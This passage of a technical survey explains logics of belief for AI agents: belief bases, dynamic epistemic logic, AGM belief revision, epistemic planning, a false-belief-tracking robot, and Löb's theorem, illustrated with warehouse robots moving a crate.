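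Fagin and Halpern's 1985 paper also presents a logic of local reasoning, which treats an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. One cluster can contain p and another ¬p without the agent believing p ∧ ¬p. But each cluster still contains every logical consequence of its beliefs, so the logic can model an agent with conflicting information but not one that puts limited effort into reasoning.

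In 1975, Hintikka proposed letting arrows lead to impossible worlds, where logical truths can fail. An impossible world is a list of sentences that count as true there, and the list need not obey the usual clauses for "not" and "and". Suppose that one of b's arrows leads to an impossible world that lists p and p → q but not q, and the others lead to ordinary worlds where all three are true. Then b believes p and p → q but does not believe q. Validity still depends only on the ordinary worlds, so the logic outside the belief operator stays classical.

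Without restrictions on the impossible worlds, this logic excludes no set of beliefs. For any list of sentences, a single arrow to an impossible world with exactly that list gives b exactly those beliefs. Levesque's 1984 logic restricts the worlds by using situations in which a sentence may be true, false, both or neither, while "and" and "or" behave normally. An agent can then believe p and ¬p ∨ q without believing q, because p can be both true and false in a situation where q is not true. But the agent still draws every consequence that this weaker logic allows, immediately and without any computational effort. It is also unclear which part of a program an impossible world would correspond to.

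### Giving the agent its own rules and its own clock

Kurt Konolige's 1986 book *A Deduction Model of Belief* bases its model of belief on the agent's program instead. The agent stores a set of sentences and has its own inference rules, which may be incomplete. It believes whatever those rules can derive from the set. Suppose agent b's only rule derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. If b stores p and p → q, it believes q, but if it stores only p → q and ¬q, it does not believe ¬p, because its rule cannot derive that. The modeller can take the rules from the agent's code, and they can differ from the rules of the logic the modeller uses to reason about the agent.

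This model leaves out time, so the agent already believes a conclusion even if deriving it takes a million steps. Algorithmic knowledge has the same limitation. In that approach, each state comes with an algorithm, and the agent knows φ if the algorithm returns "yes" for φ. Alechina and Logan point out in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents* that the computation is treated as instantaneous.

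Step logics, introduced in *Step-logics* (Drapkin and Perlis, 1986), account for the time that reasoning takes by letting the agent make one round of inferences per step. Let r mean "the truck will leave late", and suppose that b stores p, p → q and q → r. At step 0 it believes p but neither q nor r. It believes q at step 1 and r at step 2. The modeller can then ask whether b reaches r soon enough to warn the driver. The modeller can also limit memory by fixing how many sentences a state can hold. Once the state is full, a new conclusion has to overwrite an old one.

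Alechina and Logan consider it arguably safest to treat each inference as a separate transition of the system, because the modeller then assumes no closure. But the modeller must know how quickly and in what order the program makes its inferences, and the number of states to check grows with every intermediate conclusion.

### Belief bases

Emiliano Lorini's semantics keeps both explicit and implicit belief and defines them from the same stored list. The weighted lists in Lorini and Rozplokhas's committee example were a graded version of it. A state consists of a belief base for each agent and the set of atoms that are true. Write E_a α for "a explicitly believes α", and keep B_a for implicit belief. The definitions are:

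- E_a α is true at a state S if and only if α is in a's base at S.
- Agent a has an arrow from S to S′ if and only if every sentence in a's base at S is true at S′.
- B_a φ is true at S if and only if φ is true at every state that a's arrows from S lead to.

The modeller can also consider only a set of states, called the context, that fit what the agents commonly take for granted. Sentences in a base may contain E but not B. This avoids circularity, because the modeller can check whether a sentence such as E_b p is true by looking in b's base, before drawing any arrows.

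*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini, 2018) illustrates this with two agents who take p → q for granted, and the crate story fits the same pattern. The crate is now in bay 2 and the door is clear, so p and q are both false. Robot a's belief base is {¬p, E_b p}, and robot b's is {p, E_a p}. The context contains all states where p → q is true.

Robot b's arrows lead only to states where p is true, and the context makes q true at all of these. So B_b q is true although E_b q is false. Robot b has the false information that the door is blocked, but has not drawn that conclusion. Robot a's arrows lead only to states where b's base contains p. B_b q is true at each of these for the same reason, so B_a B_b q is true. If E_a p were missing from b's base, b would have no view on what a believes about the crate.

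Lorini objects that Kripke models do not show where the arrows come from. Here they come from four sentences, which a programmer could find in the robots' memory. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, also derive awareness from an agent's belief base, so that an agent is aware of an atom if some sentence in its base contains it. The gain is in showing where the arrows and awareness come from, not in what the language can express. Lorini (2018) translates his whole logic into Fagin and Halpern's logic of awareness, mapping explicit belief to explicit belief and implicit belief to implicit belief.

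Implicit belief is still omniscient. Lorini (2019), in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, proves that the formulas about implicit belief that are valid in this semantics are exactly those valid in all Kripke models. So K holds, but D, 4 and 5 need further conditions. D requires each base to be true in some state of the context. If b's base contains both p and ¬p, b has no accessible states and implicitly believes everything, though its explicit beliefs are still only the sentences in its base.

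As with a robot's stored map, axioms 4 and 5 can fail because b may have a different base in some of the states where every sentence in its current base is true. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) gives the same remedy: the definition of the arrows must also require the agent's base to be the same at S′ as at S. Implicit belief then obeys both axioms. Explicit belief cannot obey axiom 4 if the base is finite and non-empty, since a base containing p would also need E_b p, E_b E_b p and so on.

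The practical attraction of belief bases is that they keep models small. De Lima and colleagues calculate that a Kripke model of a card game with four players, each holding five of 50 cards, needs 5.5 × 10^23 states. With belief bases, the modeller gives only the actual state and, for each agent, a finite vocabulary of sentences that its base might contain. The program translates the question into a formula with a true-or-false variable for each atom and each possible explicit belief, so it never builds the full set of states. In this translation, "agent a implicitly believes φ" becomes a statement about all values of those variables that fit agent a's base.

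De Lima and colleagues prove that model checking in this form is PSPACE-complete. Model checking an ordinary Kripke model takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but this does not help when the model is too large to write down.

They timed their program on an example in which each child in a family would rather tidy up with help than alone. Each child has a vocabulary of four sentences.

| Children | Possible states | Time in seconds |
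|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^18 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 2^180 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 2^360 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 2^720 | 2.38 |
| 60 | 2^1080 | 5.67 |

These running times are good for a MacBook Air, and they show that a huge number of states does not necessarily make a question hard to answer. But the example is an easy one, because the children all have the same four sentences with the names changed, and none of the sentences is about what another child believes. The crate story needs sentences about other agents' beliefs from the start. De Lima and colleagues also implemented only the static part of their language, so the program cannot yet check what happens after an agent adds a sentence to its base or deletes one. Revising a base that has become inconsistent is a further problem, which belongs to the study of belief change.

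Belief bases also provide nothing between explicit and implicit belief. Explicit belief is not closed under inference at all, so an agent whose base contains p ∧ q need not explicitly believe p, while implicit belief is completely closed. Most programs make some inferences and not others, so the modeller has to decide how much closure to assume for them.

### Matching closure to the program

In *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, Alechina, Dastani and colleagues propose modelling beliefs as closed under an inference only if the program performs that inference. Closure under classical logic is therefore right for a program that contains a full classical reasoner, but wrong for one that only looks up literals (atoms and negated atoms) in a database.

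Suppose that robot b's database contains the single entry p, and that the crate really is in bay 1 and blocks the door. The program contains the instruction "if q, go round; otherwise, drive through the door". The modeller knows the layout of the warehouse and leaves out any world where the crate is in bay 1 and the door is clear. That leaves three worlds:

- w1, where p and q are both true
- w2, where only q is true, because something else blocks the door
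- w3, where neither is true

The modeller draws b's arrows to the worlds where the database is correct, so every arrow leads to w1. This relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean, as KD45 requires. At w1, b believes p, and since q is also true there, b believes q. The modeller concludes that b will go round the crate, but the program looks for q in the database, does not find it, and drives into the crate.

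In the model, b believes p → q because the modeller left out a world, even though b has no entry for p → q and no way to store one. The mismatch is worse in SimpleAPL, the small agent language that Alechina and colleagues study. Its database holds only positive atoms, and a test for ¬q succeeds whenever q is missing. Robot b would therefore act as if the door were clear, while in the KD45 model it believes the door is not clear.

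The modeller can correct the model by making B_b q true only when q is in the database, or the programmer can correct the robot by adding a rule that enters q whenever p is entered. The added rule justifies closure under that one inference, but not under the rest of logic.

If we define an agent's knowledge as whatever is true in every state where its memory is the same, we can credit it with knowledge it doesn't have, even when no inference is involved. Alechina and Logan describe a system in which only one overall state is compatible with the agent's current memory, and only one state can come next. By this definition, the agent knows everything about the next state, even if nothing in its memory concerns the future. They propose instead a fixed translation from memory to beliefs. For instance, if the memory cell for a temperature sensor contains 20, the agent believes that it is 20 degrees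 outside. If the sensor fails, the agent may have no belief about the temperature.

For programs that do reason, Alechina and Logan allow a modeller to assume closure only if it is under the inferences the program really makes, and only if the program finishes making them quickly compared with the time scale of the model. Many rule-based programs use forward chaining, applying their rules to the stored facts until nothing new appears. If a robot's program does this in a fraction of a second and the modeller only cares what the robot does from minute to minute, the robot's beliefs can count as closed under its rules. Rules that involve arithmetic may keep producing new facts forever, in which case some of the beliefs in the model would never appear in the robot. The modeller can then add a cut-off. If the modeller checks the robot every ten minutes, the robot's beliefs are whatever ten minutes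 of forward chaining produce.

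## Updating beliefs when something happens

The two-world model of the crate story records what the robots believe after the move, but the modeller had to draw its arrows by hand. That is impractical for a robot that sees hundreds of events an hour. In dynamic epistemic logic, the modeller describes each event instead, and a fixed rule computes the new model from the old one.

### Public announcements

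The simplest event is a true message that all agents hear and accept, and that each agent believes the others have heard and accepted. An announcement of φ updates a model by deleting every world where φ is false, along with the arrows to and from it. The formula [φ!]ψ means "after φ is announced, ψ is true".

Suppose robot b does not know whether p, the proposition that the crate is in bay 1, is true. The model has two worlds, u1, where p is true, and u2, where p is false, and b has arrows from each world to both. The actual world is u1. When a loudspeaker announces p, u2 is removed. The only arrow b has left goes from u1 back to u1, so b believes p.

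An announcement can also make itself false. Suppose the loudspeaker announces "the crate is in bay 1, and b does not believe that it is", in symbols p ∧ ¬B_b p. This is true at u1, where b still considers u2 possible, and false at u2. The announcement therefore deletes u2, b comes to believe p, and the sentence becomes false. Logicians call this a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore, who noticed that it is absurd to assert "p, but I do not believe p".

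Yamada (2026) points out in *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* that b cannot believe the sentence in KD45. Robot b would have to believe p and also believe that it does not believe p. By axiom 4, it would then believe that it does believe p, but axiom D rules out contradictory beliefs. A robot that stores incoming messages should therefore record this one as describing the moment before it arrived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), sentences built from atoms and negated atoms using only "and", "or" and belief operators never cause this problem.

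Yamada uses a variant in which an announcement cuts the arrows to worlds where the message is false but keeps the worlds, so it can model false messages that agents believe. For example, if u2 is the actual world and the message is "p, or b believes p", the message is false at u2 and true at u1. Agent b therefore keeps only its arrows to u1 and comes to believe p. This belief makes the message true, although the crate is still not in bay 1.

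Announcements of either kind don't let the language of belief express anything new, because a modeller can translate any formula that contains them into an equivalent one that doesn't. For example, [φ!]B_a ψ is equivalent to φ → B_a [φ!]ψ, which means that what a will believe after a true message depends on what a already believes about the message's effects. This translation no longer works once the language includes common belief.

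### Events that some agents miss

No public announcement can represent the move, because b does not learn of it. In 1998, Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki dealt with such cases by giving events the same structure as worlds, so that an agent can be unsure or mistaken about which event is taking place. An event model has four parts, the last of which is a later addition:

- a finite set of events
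- arrows for each agent, where an arrow from e to f means that when e happens, the agent considers it possible that f is happening
- a precondition for each event, which is a formula that must be true for the event to happen
- a postcondition for each event, which lists the atoms that the event makes true or false

The product update combines a Kripke model with an event model:

- The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) where the precondition of e is true at w.
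- Agent a has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if and only if it had an arrow from w to v and has one from e to f.
- An atom is true at (w, e) if e makes it true, or if e leaves it alone and it was true at w.

The crate story starts from a single world s, where p is true and each robot has an arrow from s to itself. Event m, "a moves the crate", has precondition p and makes p false. Event n, "nothing happens", is always possible and changes nothing. Robot a knows which event is happening, so its arrows lead from each event to itself. Robot b does not suspect the move, so its arrows lead from both events to n.

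Both events are possible at s, so the new worlds are (s, m), where p is false, and (s, n), where p is true. Robot a's arrows lead from each world to itself, and robot b's lead from both worlds to (s, n). Renaming (s, m) to w1 and (s, n) to w2 gives the two-world model. Robot b still believes p because it believes n is happening, and n doesn't change p. The modeller therefore needs no separate principle of inertia.

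A small change to the event model covers the case in which agent a suspects that b watched on a camera. The modeller adds an event m′, "a moves the crate and b sees it", then draws an arrow for b from m′ to itself and arrows for a from each of m and m′ to both. The product update then produces the third world automatically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the difficult part is deciding which arrows to draw between events.

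Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* formalises the Sally-Anne task this way, along with a task about what one character believes another believes. In another of Bolander's examples, the update captures an agent's inference. Three agents stand near a door, and only the third knows whether it is locked. The first agent tries the door, and the other two cannot see whether it opens. One possible event has the precondition "unlocked" and opens the door, while the other has the precondition "locked" and changes nothing. In the updated model, only the second agent is unsure whether the door opened, because the third agent's earlier knowledge rules out one of the events.

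Event models are more general than public announcements, but they make formulas harder to check. Checking a formula in a given model takes polynomial time with public announcements, but is PSPACE-complete with event models. The number of worlds can also grow quickly. If each event has one alternative that is always possible, the number can double each time, so ten events in a row can turn one world into 1,024. Software can often delete or merge many of these worlds.

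### When the news contradicts a belief

Robot b now drives back and sees that bay 1 is empty, while a watches. Treating this as an announcement of ¬p deletes w2, the world that b's only arrow from w1 pointed to. Robot b then considers no world possible, so it believes every sentence, and axiom D fails. If b's program has one instruction for when it believes the door is blocked and another for when it believes the door is clear, both now apply.

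The modeller could preserve D by allowing only announcements that every agent already considers possible, but that would exclude the observation b has just made. The model does not record what b would believe instead if it turned out to be wrong about p.

A plausibility model supplies this by ranking the worlds that each agent has not ruled out. An agent believes whatever is true at all the most plausible of these worlds. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Pacuit, 2012) also defines conditional belief, on which agent a believes ψ given φ if ψ is true at the most plausible worlds where φ is true.

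Suppose b ranks three worlds, from most to least plausible:

1. k1: the crate is still in bay 1.
2. k2: a has moved it to bay 2.
3. k3: a has loaded it onto a truck.

The actual world is k2. Robot a knows what it did, so in each world it considers only that world possible. Robot b's most plausible world is k1, so b believes p and believes that a believes p. When b sees that bay 1 is empty, it rules out k1, and k2 becomes its most plausible world. Robot b now believes that the crate is in bay 2, as it already did conditionally on ¬p. If bay 2 had also been empty, b would have concluded that the crate was on the truck. A true observation cannot leave b without worlds, because b has not ruled out the actual one.

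If b hears over an unreliable radio that bay 1 is empty, it should keep all the worlds and only reorder them. A soft update ranks the worlds where the message is true above the others and keeps the old order within each group. Robot b's order becomes k2, k3, k1. It believes that the crate is in bay 2, but it can return to k1 if it later sees the crate in bay 1.

The modeller has to specify more than an agent's current beliefs, because agents with the same beliefs may revise them differently. In Pacuit's example, Ann and Bob both believe that two hidden coins lie heads up. Ann thinks the coins are independent, so if she learned that the first was tails, she would still believe the second was heads. Bob thinks they are linked, so he would then believe that both were tails.

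### Rules for changing one's mind

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson listed postulates that any rational change of belief should satisfy, rather than building a model. Their theory, known as AGM, represents an agent's beliefs by a set X of sentences that contains everything that follows from it. It has three operations: expansion (X + φ) adds φ and removes nothing, contraction (X ÷ φ) removes φ, and revision (X ∗ φ) adds φ while keeping the beliefs consistent.

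The postulates for expansion require the result to be closed under consequence and to contain both X and φ. They also require that expansion change nothing if X already contains φ, that expanding a larger set never give a smaller result, and that the result be no larger than the other postulates demand. The only operation that satisfies them all defines X + φ as the set of consequences of X together with φ. Contraction and revision leave the agent more choice. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) lists the eight postulates for revision, which match those for contraction fairly closely.

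| Contraction | Revision |
|---|---|
| Closure: X ÷ φ contains all its consequences | Closure: X ∗ φ contains all its consequences |
| Success: φ is not in X ÷ φ, unless φ is a logical truth | Success: φ is in X ∗ φ |
| Inclusion: X ÷ φ ⊆ X | Inclusion: X ∗ φ ⊆ X + φ |
| Vacuity: if φ is not in X, then X ÷ φ = X | Vacuity: if ¬φ is not in X, then X ∗ φ = X + φ |
| Extensionality: equivalent sentences give the same result | Extensionality: equivalent sentences give the same result |
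| Recovery: X ⊆ (X ÷ φ) + φ | Consistency: X ∗ φ is consistent if φ is |
| Overlap: what is in both X ÷ φ and X ÷ ψ is in X ÷ (φ ∧ ψ) | Superexpansion: X ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (X ∗ φ) + ψ |
| Conjunctive inclusion: if φ is not in X ÷ (φ ∧ ψ), then X ÷ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ X ÷ φ | Subexpansion: if ¬ψ is not in X ∗ φ, then (X ∗ φ) + ψ ⊆ X ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) |

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of the other two operations: X ∗ φ = (X ÷ ¬φ) + φ. When b sees the empty bay, it first gives up p and then adds ¬p. Without the first step, its beliefs would become inconsistent.

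Which beliefs an agent gives up along with p depends on its priorities, which a plausibility ranking can represent. The postulates leave this choice open. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that a revision satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it can be produced by ranking worlds by plausibility and keeping the most plausible ones where the new sentence is true.

Recovery, the most disputed postulate, requires that an agent that gives up φ and then accepts it again regain all its original beliefs. Sven Ove Hansson objected in 1991 with an example about Cleopatra's son, and a warehouse example can show the same problem. Suppose b reads in a log that the crate is in bay 1, and so also believes that it is in bay 1 or bay 2. The log turns out to belong to another warehouse, and b gives up both beliefs. A reliable message then says that the crate is in bay 1 or bay 2. Recovery requires b to believe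 again that the crate is in bay 1, although b's only reason for believing this was the wrong log.

Makinson replied that such examples rely on information about which belief supports which, which an AGM belief set does not contain. This defends the postulate for agents that do not record reasons for their beliefs, but many programs do record them. If b's belief base contains only the log entry, deleting the entry also removes whatever followed from it, and the later message does not restore the entry.

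The dispute also matters less for revision than for contraction. The extra beliefs that recovery requires b to keep when it gives up ¬φ all have the form ¬φ → χ. The second step of the Levi identity adds φ, which entails all of them anyway. A designer whose robot only revises its beliefs therefore doesn't need to settle the dispute.

The success postulate for revision requires an agent to believe whatever it hears, including readings from a broken sensor. One solution is to screen messages before revising, so that b ignores any that conflict with beliefs it protects. Another is to revise by "the sensor reports that bay 1 is empty", which is true even if the sensor is faulty, and let b's ranking determine whether b believes the report. The Moore sentence is a different problem, because b cannot believe that it is true after the message. Success can still hold if the postulate only requires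 b to believe that the sentence was true before the message.

### Revising more than once

AGM constrains single revisions and says almost nothing about how one revision affects the next. An agent could accept that bay 1 is empty and then reshuffle its ranking of the other possibilities at random. In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four conditions for revising by φ and then by ψ:

- DP1: if ψ implies φ, the result is the same as revising by ψ alone.
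- DP2: if ψ contradicts φ, the result is also the same as revising by ψ alone.
- DP3: if revising by ψ alone would make the agent believe φ, it still believes φ after both revisions.
- DP4: if revising by ψ alone would not make the agent believe ¬φ, it does not believe ¬φ after both revisions.

When worlds are ranked by plausibility, DP1 and DP2 require that news of φ leave the order unchanged among the worlds where φ is true and among those where it is false. Under DP3 and DP4, the news never makes a world where φ is true less plausible relative to one where φ is false. The soft update satisfies all four.

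DP2 can discard good information. Suppose b has no view about the door and hears that the crate is in bay 2 and the door is clear. It then hears that the crate is not in bay 2. The second message contradicts the conjunction in the first, so DP2 makes b forget what it heard about the door as well. A designer can avoid this by splitting the first message into two, but must then decide which parts of a message are independent.

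The postulates are harder to state for several agents. A world in a Kripke model determines whether each sentence about the agents' beliefs is true, so the set of such sentences true at one world cannot properly include the set true at another. Thielscher and Son therefore compare only what each agent believes about the facts, and revise by sentences such as B_b ¬p. Their simplest operation satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates, but it violates DP2 and is drastic. If the news contradicts b's beliefs, b keeps only the news and its consequences, and every other agent loses all its beliefs about the facts.

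A second operation uses an event model and does not change the other agents' beliefs about the facts. If b was unsure, the update removes the worlds where the news is false. If b was mistaken, the update changes the facts in each world b considers possible to make the news true there. This operation satisfies DP1 and DP2 only in restricted cases.

Thielscher and Son state that a third operation, which changes the facts in every case and never removes worlds, satisfies all their postulates. But it appears to violate vacuity. Suppose robot b is unsure whether the crate is in bay 1, but believes that the door is blocked if and only if the crate is there. On learning that the crate is in bay 1, b should conclude that the door is blocked. Instead, the operation takes the world where the bay is empty and the door is clear, puts the crate in the bay, and leaves the door clear. Robot b then has no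 view about whether the door is blocked. This would be reasonable if someone had just put the crate there without blocking the door, but not if b was finding out where the crate had been all along.

### Losing a belief without gaining one

Sometimes an agent should stop believing something without coming to believe the opposite, as when b hears that the crate might have been moved and should now have no view on p. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) proves that the standard plausibility update cannot produce this change in an agent that ranks one world strictly above another. The update ranks new worlds by the plausibility of the events and uses the old ranking only to break ties. If the events are equally plausible, the old strict preference survives; otherwise, a new one replaces it. Using several copies of each world does not help, because the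 change would require an endless sequence of ever more plausible copies.

Their alternative works on ordinary Kripke models. After an announcement that φ might be false, each agent that believes φ at a world gains arrows from that world to every world where φ is false. In the two-world model, announcing that p might be false adds arrows for b from both worlds to w1, so b is now unsure whether p is true.

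No agent loses an arrow, so axiom D still holds, but axiom 5 may fail. At w2, robot a also believed p, so it gains an arrow from w2 to w1, where it still believes ¬p. At w2 it doesn't believe ¬p, because it keeps an arrow to a world where p is true. But the new arrow means it considers it possible that it does believe ¬p, which violates axiom 5. Belardinelli and Zhang place no conditions on the arrows, so they can model agents that are wrong about their own beliefs. A modeller who wants KD45 has to check after each update that its axioms still hold.

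The method can also remove too many beliefs. If the model contains a world where bay 1 is empty and the building is on fire, b will start to consider that world possible too. A plausibility ranking could limit the additions to the most plausible worlds where p is false. Recovery does not hold in general here either. For example, a may believe that a third robot has no view on p, and a later public announcement of p removes that belief.

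*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) surveys what it takes to run belief change on a real agent. AGM operations are co-NP-complete in the worst case, so exact methods may be too slow for a large set of beliefs. The theory also gives little guidance on where the agent's priorities should come from, or on data structures and algorithms. Almeida and Casals think the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to use in real agents, and that programs from the 1970s and 1980s still offer lessons. These included truth maintenance systems, which recorded the reasons for each belief so that they could withdraw it when those reasons failed.

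### Planning what others will believe

In epistemic planning, software searches for actions that lead to a wanted state of belief. The input is a starting model, an event model for each available action, and a goal formula. Suppose the goal is ¬p ∧ B_b ¬p, meaning that the crate has left bay 1 and b believes that it has. Agent a can move the crate while b watches, but if b is away, a must move it and then tell b.

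A planner that updates by deletion would accept the second plan for the wrong reason. The message contradicts b's belief, so b ends up believing everything, including ¬p. The designer can add "b does not believe a contradiction" to the goal, but then no plan achieves it if the only actions are moving the crate and telling b. With a plausibility model, the second plan works as intended.

Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that epistemic planning is decidable for one agent but only semi-decidable for several. A program that tries all plans in order of length will find one if it exists, but may run forever if none does. With one KD45 agent and finitely many atoms, there are only finitely many states, because each is determined by the facts and the combinations of facts that the agent considers possible. With several agents, beliefs about beliefs can be nested without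 limit, which is enough to simulate a computer with unlimited memory.

Planning for several agents becomes decidable again if no precondition or postcondition mentions beliefs. Moving the crate meets this condition, since its precondition is p and its postcondition is ¬p. Telling b that it is mistaken does not, because its precondition, ¬p ∧ B_b p, includes a belief of b's. A designer who needs actions like this can limit the length of plans, but then a failed search shows only that no plan exists within the limit.

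### A robot that tracks false beliefs

Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, implemented this logic on Pepper, a humanoid robot. Two people stand behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes with lids. They can move the cubes and leave or enter the room. The system uses two depth cameras, neural networks and other detectors to track faces, bodies, and markers on the cubes and boxes. When a hand that has picked up a cube reaches a box and the cube disappears inside, the software records who put which cube in which box.

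Each action doubles the model. One copy of the worlds, for "nothing happens", stays as it was and represents the view of anyone who did not see the action. In the other copy, for "a moves the crate", the facts change, and the arrows of those who saw the action stay within it. The model also records who can currently see whom, which determines who saw the action. To answer "where does A believe the red cube is?", the robot looks for a box such that "A believes the cube is in this box" is true at the actual world.

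Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot took part in 25 experiments, and the robot correctly identified their false beliefs in all 25. In most, however, someone had to repeat at least one action that the robot had missed, usually because a cube moved too fast for the cameras. The result is better evidence for the robot's reasoning than for its perception, and we can't infer from it how often the robot would have succeeded without repeats.

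The robot also passed a harder test that nobody had specifically programmed it for. The cube starts in box 1. A leaves, B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves, and C moves it back. A then returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again. A and B are both right about where the cube is, but each believes that the other thinks it is in box 1. Several earlier robots and virtual characters kept a separate list of beliefs for each person and handled only beliefs about the facts, whereas this model also handles beliefs about other people's beliefs, nested to any depth.

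Dissing and Bolander used people's beliefs to decide when the robot should speak. If someone says they have come for a cube, the robot tells them where it is only if they are wrong about its location. It does the same when someone reaches for a box they wrongly believe contains a cube.

The robot assumes that its own view of the facts is correct, so if it misses a move, its model becomes wrong without any warning. Its update rule also has trouble with people who discover that they were mistaken. Suppose A wrongly believes that the cube is in box 1, comes back, and watches B take it out of box 2 and put it in box 3. The rule adds "the cube is in box 3" to the world A considers possible but does not remove "the cube is in box 1", so in the model A now believes that the cube is in both boxes. Dissing and Bolander say that handling recovery from false beliefs would require at least a plausibility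 model.

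## When an agent reasons about its own beliefs

In a Kripke model, robot b can have beliefs about its own beliefs, but a new difficulty appears if b forms its beliefs by proving them in a formal system that can describe its own proofs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any system with enough arithmetic can do this, because sentences and proofs can be given code numbers, which turns "there is a proof of φ" into a statement about numbers. If b believes exactly the theorems of such a system, the system contains a sentence Bφ that means "b believes φ", and b can prove things about its own beliefs just as it proves things about numbers.

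### Löb's theorem

Three facts about B, called the derivability conditions, hold for Peano arithmetic and the usual stronger systems:

- Necessitation: if b proves φ, it also proves Bφ.
- Axiom K: b proves B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ).
- Axiom 4: b proves Bφ → BBφ.

Necessitation holds because checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can do it itself. Axiom 4 holds because the system can also prove that such checks always succeed.

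The system contains self-referential sentences too. By Gödel's fixed-point lemma, for any φ there is a sentence ψ such that b proves ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ). In effect, ψ means "if b believes this sentence, then φ".

Now suppose that b trusts itself about φ, which means that it proves Bφ → φ.

| Line | b proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bφ → φ | assumption |
| 2 | ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ) | fixed-point lemma |
| 3 | B(ψ → (Bψ → φ)) | line 2, necessitation |
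| 4 | Bψ → B(Bψ → φ) | line 3, axiom K |
| 5 | Bψ → (BBψ → Bφ) | line 4, axiom K |
| 6 | Bψ → BBψ | axiom 4 |
| 7 | Bψ → Bφ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Bψ → φ | lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | ψ | lines 2 and 8 |
| 10 | Bψ | line 9, necessitation |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, b can prove "if I believe φ, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the work goes back to a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability. Löb's theorem implies that all such sentences are provable.

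The system can also prove the theorem about itself, in the form B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) derives this form from only the fixed-point sentence and the three conditions, so it holds for any belief operator that meets those conditions, whether or not the agent's beliefs are proofs.

Raymond Smullyan retold such results as stories about reasoners. In his 1987 book *Forever Undecided*, some of them visit an island where knights make only true statements and knaves only false ones. Suppose b believes that if it believed the crate was in bay 1, it would be right. A native tells it, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then the crate is in bay 1." Robot b can reason as follows:

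"Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight, so I will conclude that the crate is in bay 1, and I will be right. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the crate is in bay 1. But that is what he said, so he is a knight. Now I believe that he is a knight, so the crate is in bay 1."

Robot b has reached this conclusion without looking at the bay. Smullyan called a reasoner modest if it believes φ whenever it believes "if I believe φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, any reasoner that meets the three conditions and has the self-referential sentences is modest.

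If φ is a contradiction, "if I believe φ, then φ" means "my beliefs are consistent". So b can prove that its beliefs are consistent only if they are inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The clash with KD45

KD45 includes all three conditions and also makes B(Bφ → φ) valid for every φ. If robot b believes φ, then it believes the weaker sentence Bφ → φ. If it does not believe φ, then by axiom 5 it believes ¬Bφ, which also implies Bφ → φ. If the language has fixed-point sentences, Löb's theorem then gives Bφ for every φ. The robot therefore believes every contradiction, which axiom D rules out.

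Dropping axiom 5 doesn't help. D gives ¬B⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, and necessitation gives B¬B⊥. Since ¬B⊥ is equivalent to B⊥ → ⊥, Löb's theorem gives B⊥, which contradicts ¬B⊥. S4 and S5 fail as well, because applying necessitation to axiom T means the agent knows that all its knowledge is true.

KD45 is still consistent, as the two-world crate model shows. The contradiction requires a fixed-point sentence, and some of these cannot exist in that model. At w2, b's only arrow leads back to w2, so Bψ is true there exactly when ψ is. If ψ were equivalent to ¬Bψ, it would be true at w2 exactly when it was false. More generally, Löb's formula is valid on a pattern of arrows only if the pattern is transitive and has no endless path. D requires an arrow out of every world, which guarantees an endless path. A modeller can therefore use KD45 for a robot with beliefs about crates and about other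 robots' beliefs about crates, however deeply nested.

Despite the clash, an ideal reasoner can have consistent beliefs. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, an agent whose beliefs are its theorems never believes a contradiction, and a modeller can truly write ¬B⊥ about it. But the agent cannot prove this. It also cannot prove ¬Bφ for any φ, because an inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that even one sentence is unprovable would prove consistency. Axiom 5 therefore fails for every sentence the agent does not believe.

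Ahrenbach concludes more broadly that, because people can reason about self-referential sentences and advanced artificial agents will too, KD45, S4 and S5 are unsuitable for all of them. One of Ahrenbach's arguments is that these logics often already include self-reference in the form of common knowledge, where φ is common knowledge if φ is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. But this self-reference is harmless. The definition does not negate the notion it defines or put it in the "if" part of a conditional, so every Kripke model has a set of worlds that fits it. The Löb sentence does have Bψ in the "if" part of its own definition, and many models have no set of worlds that fits it.

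### Belief as an operator or as a predicate

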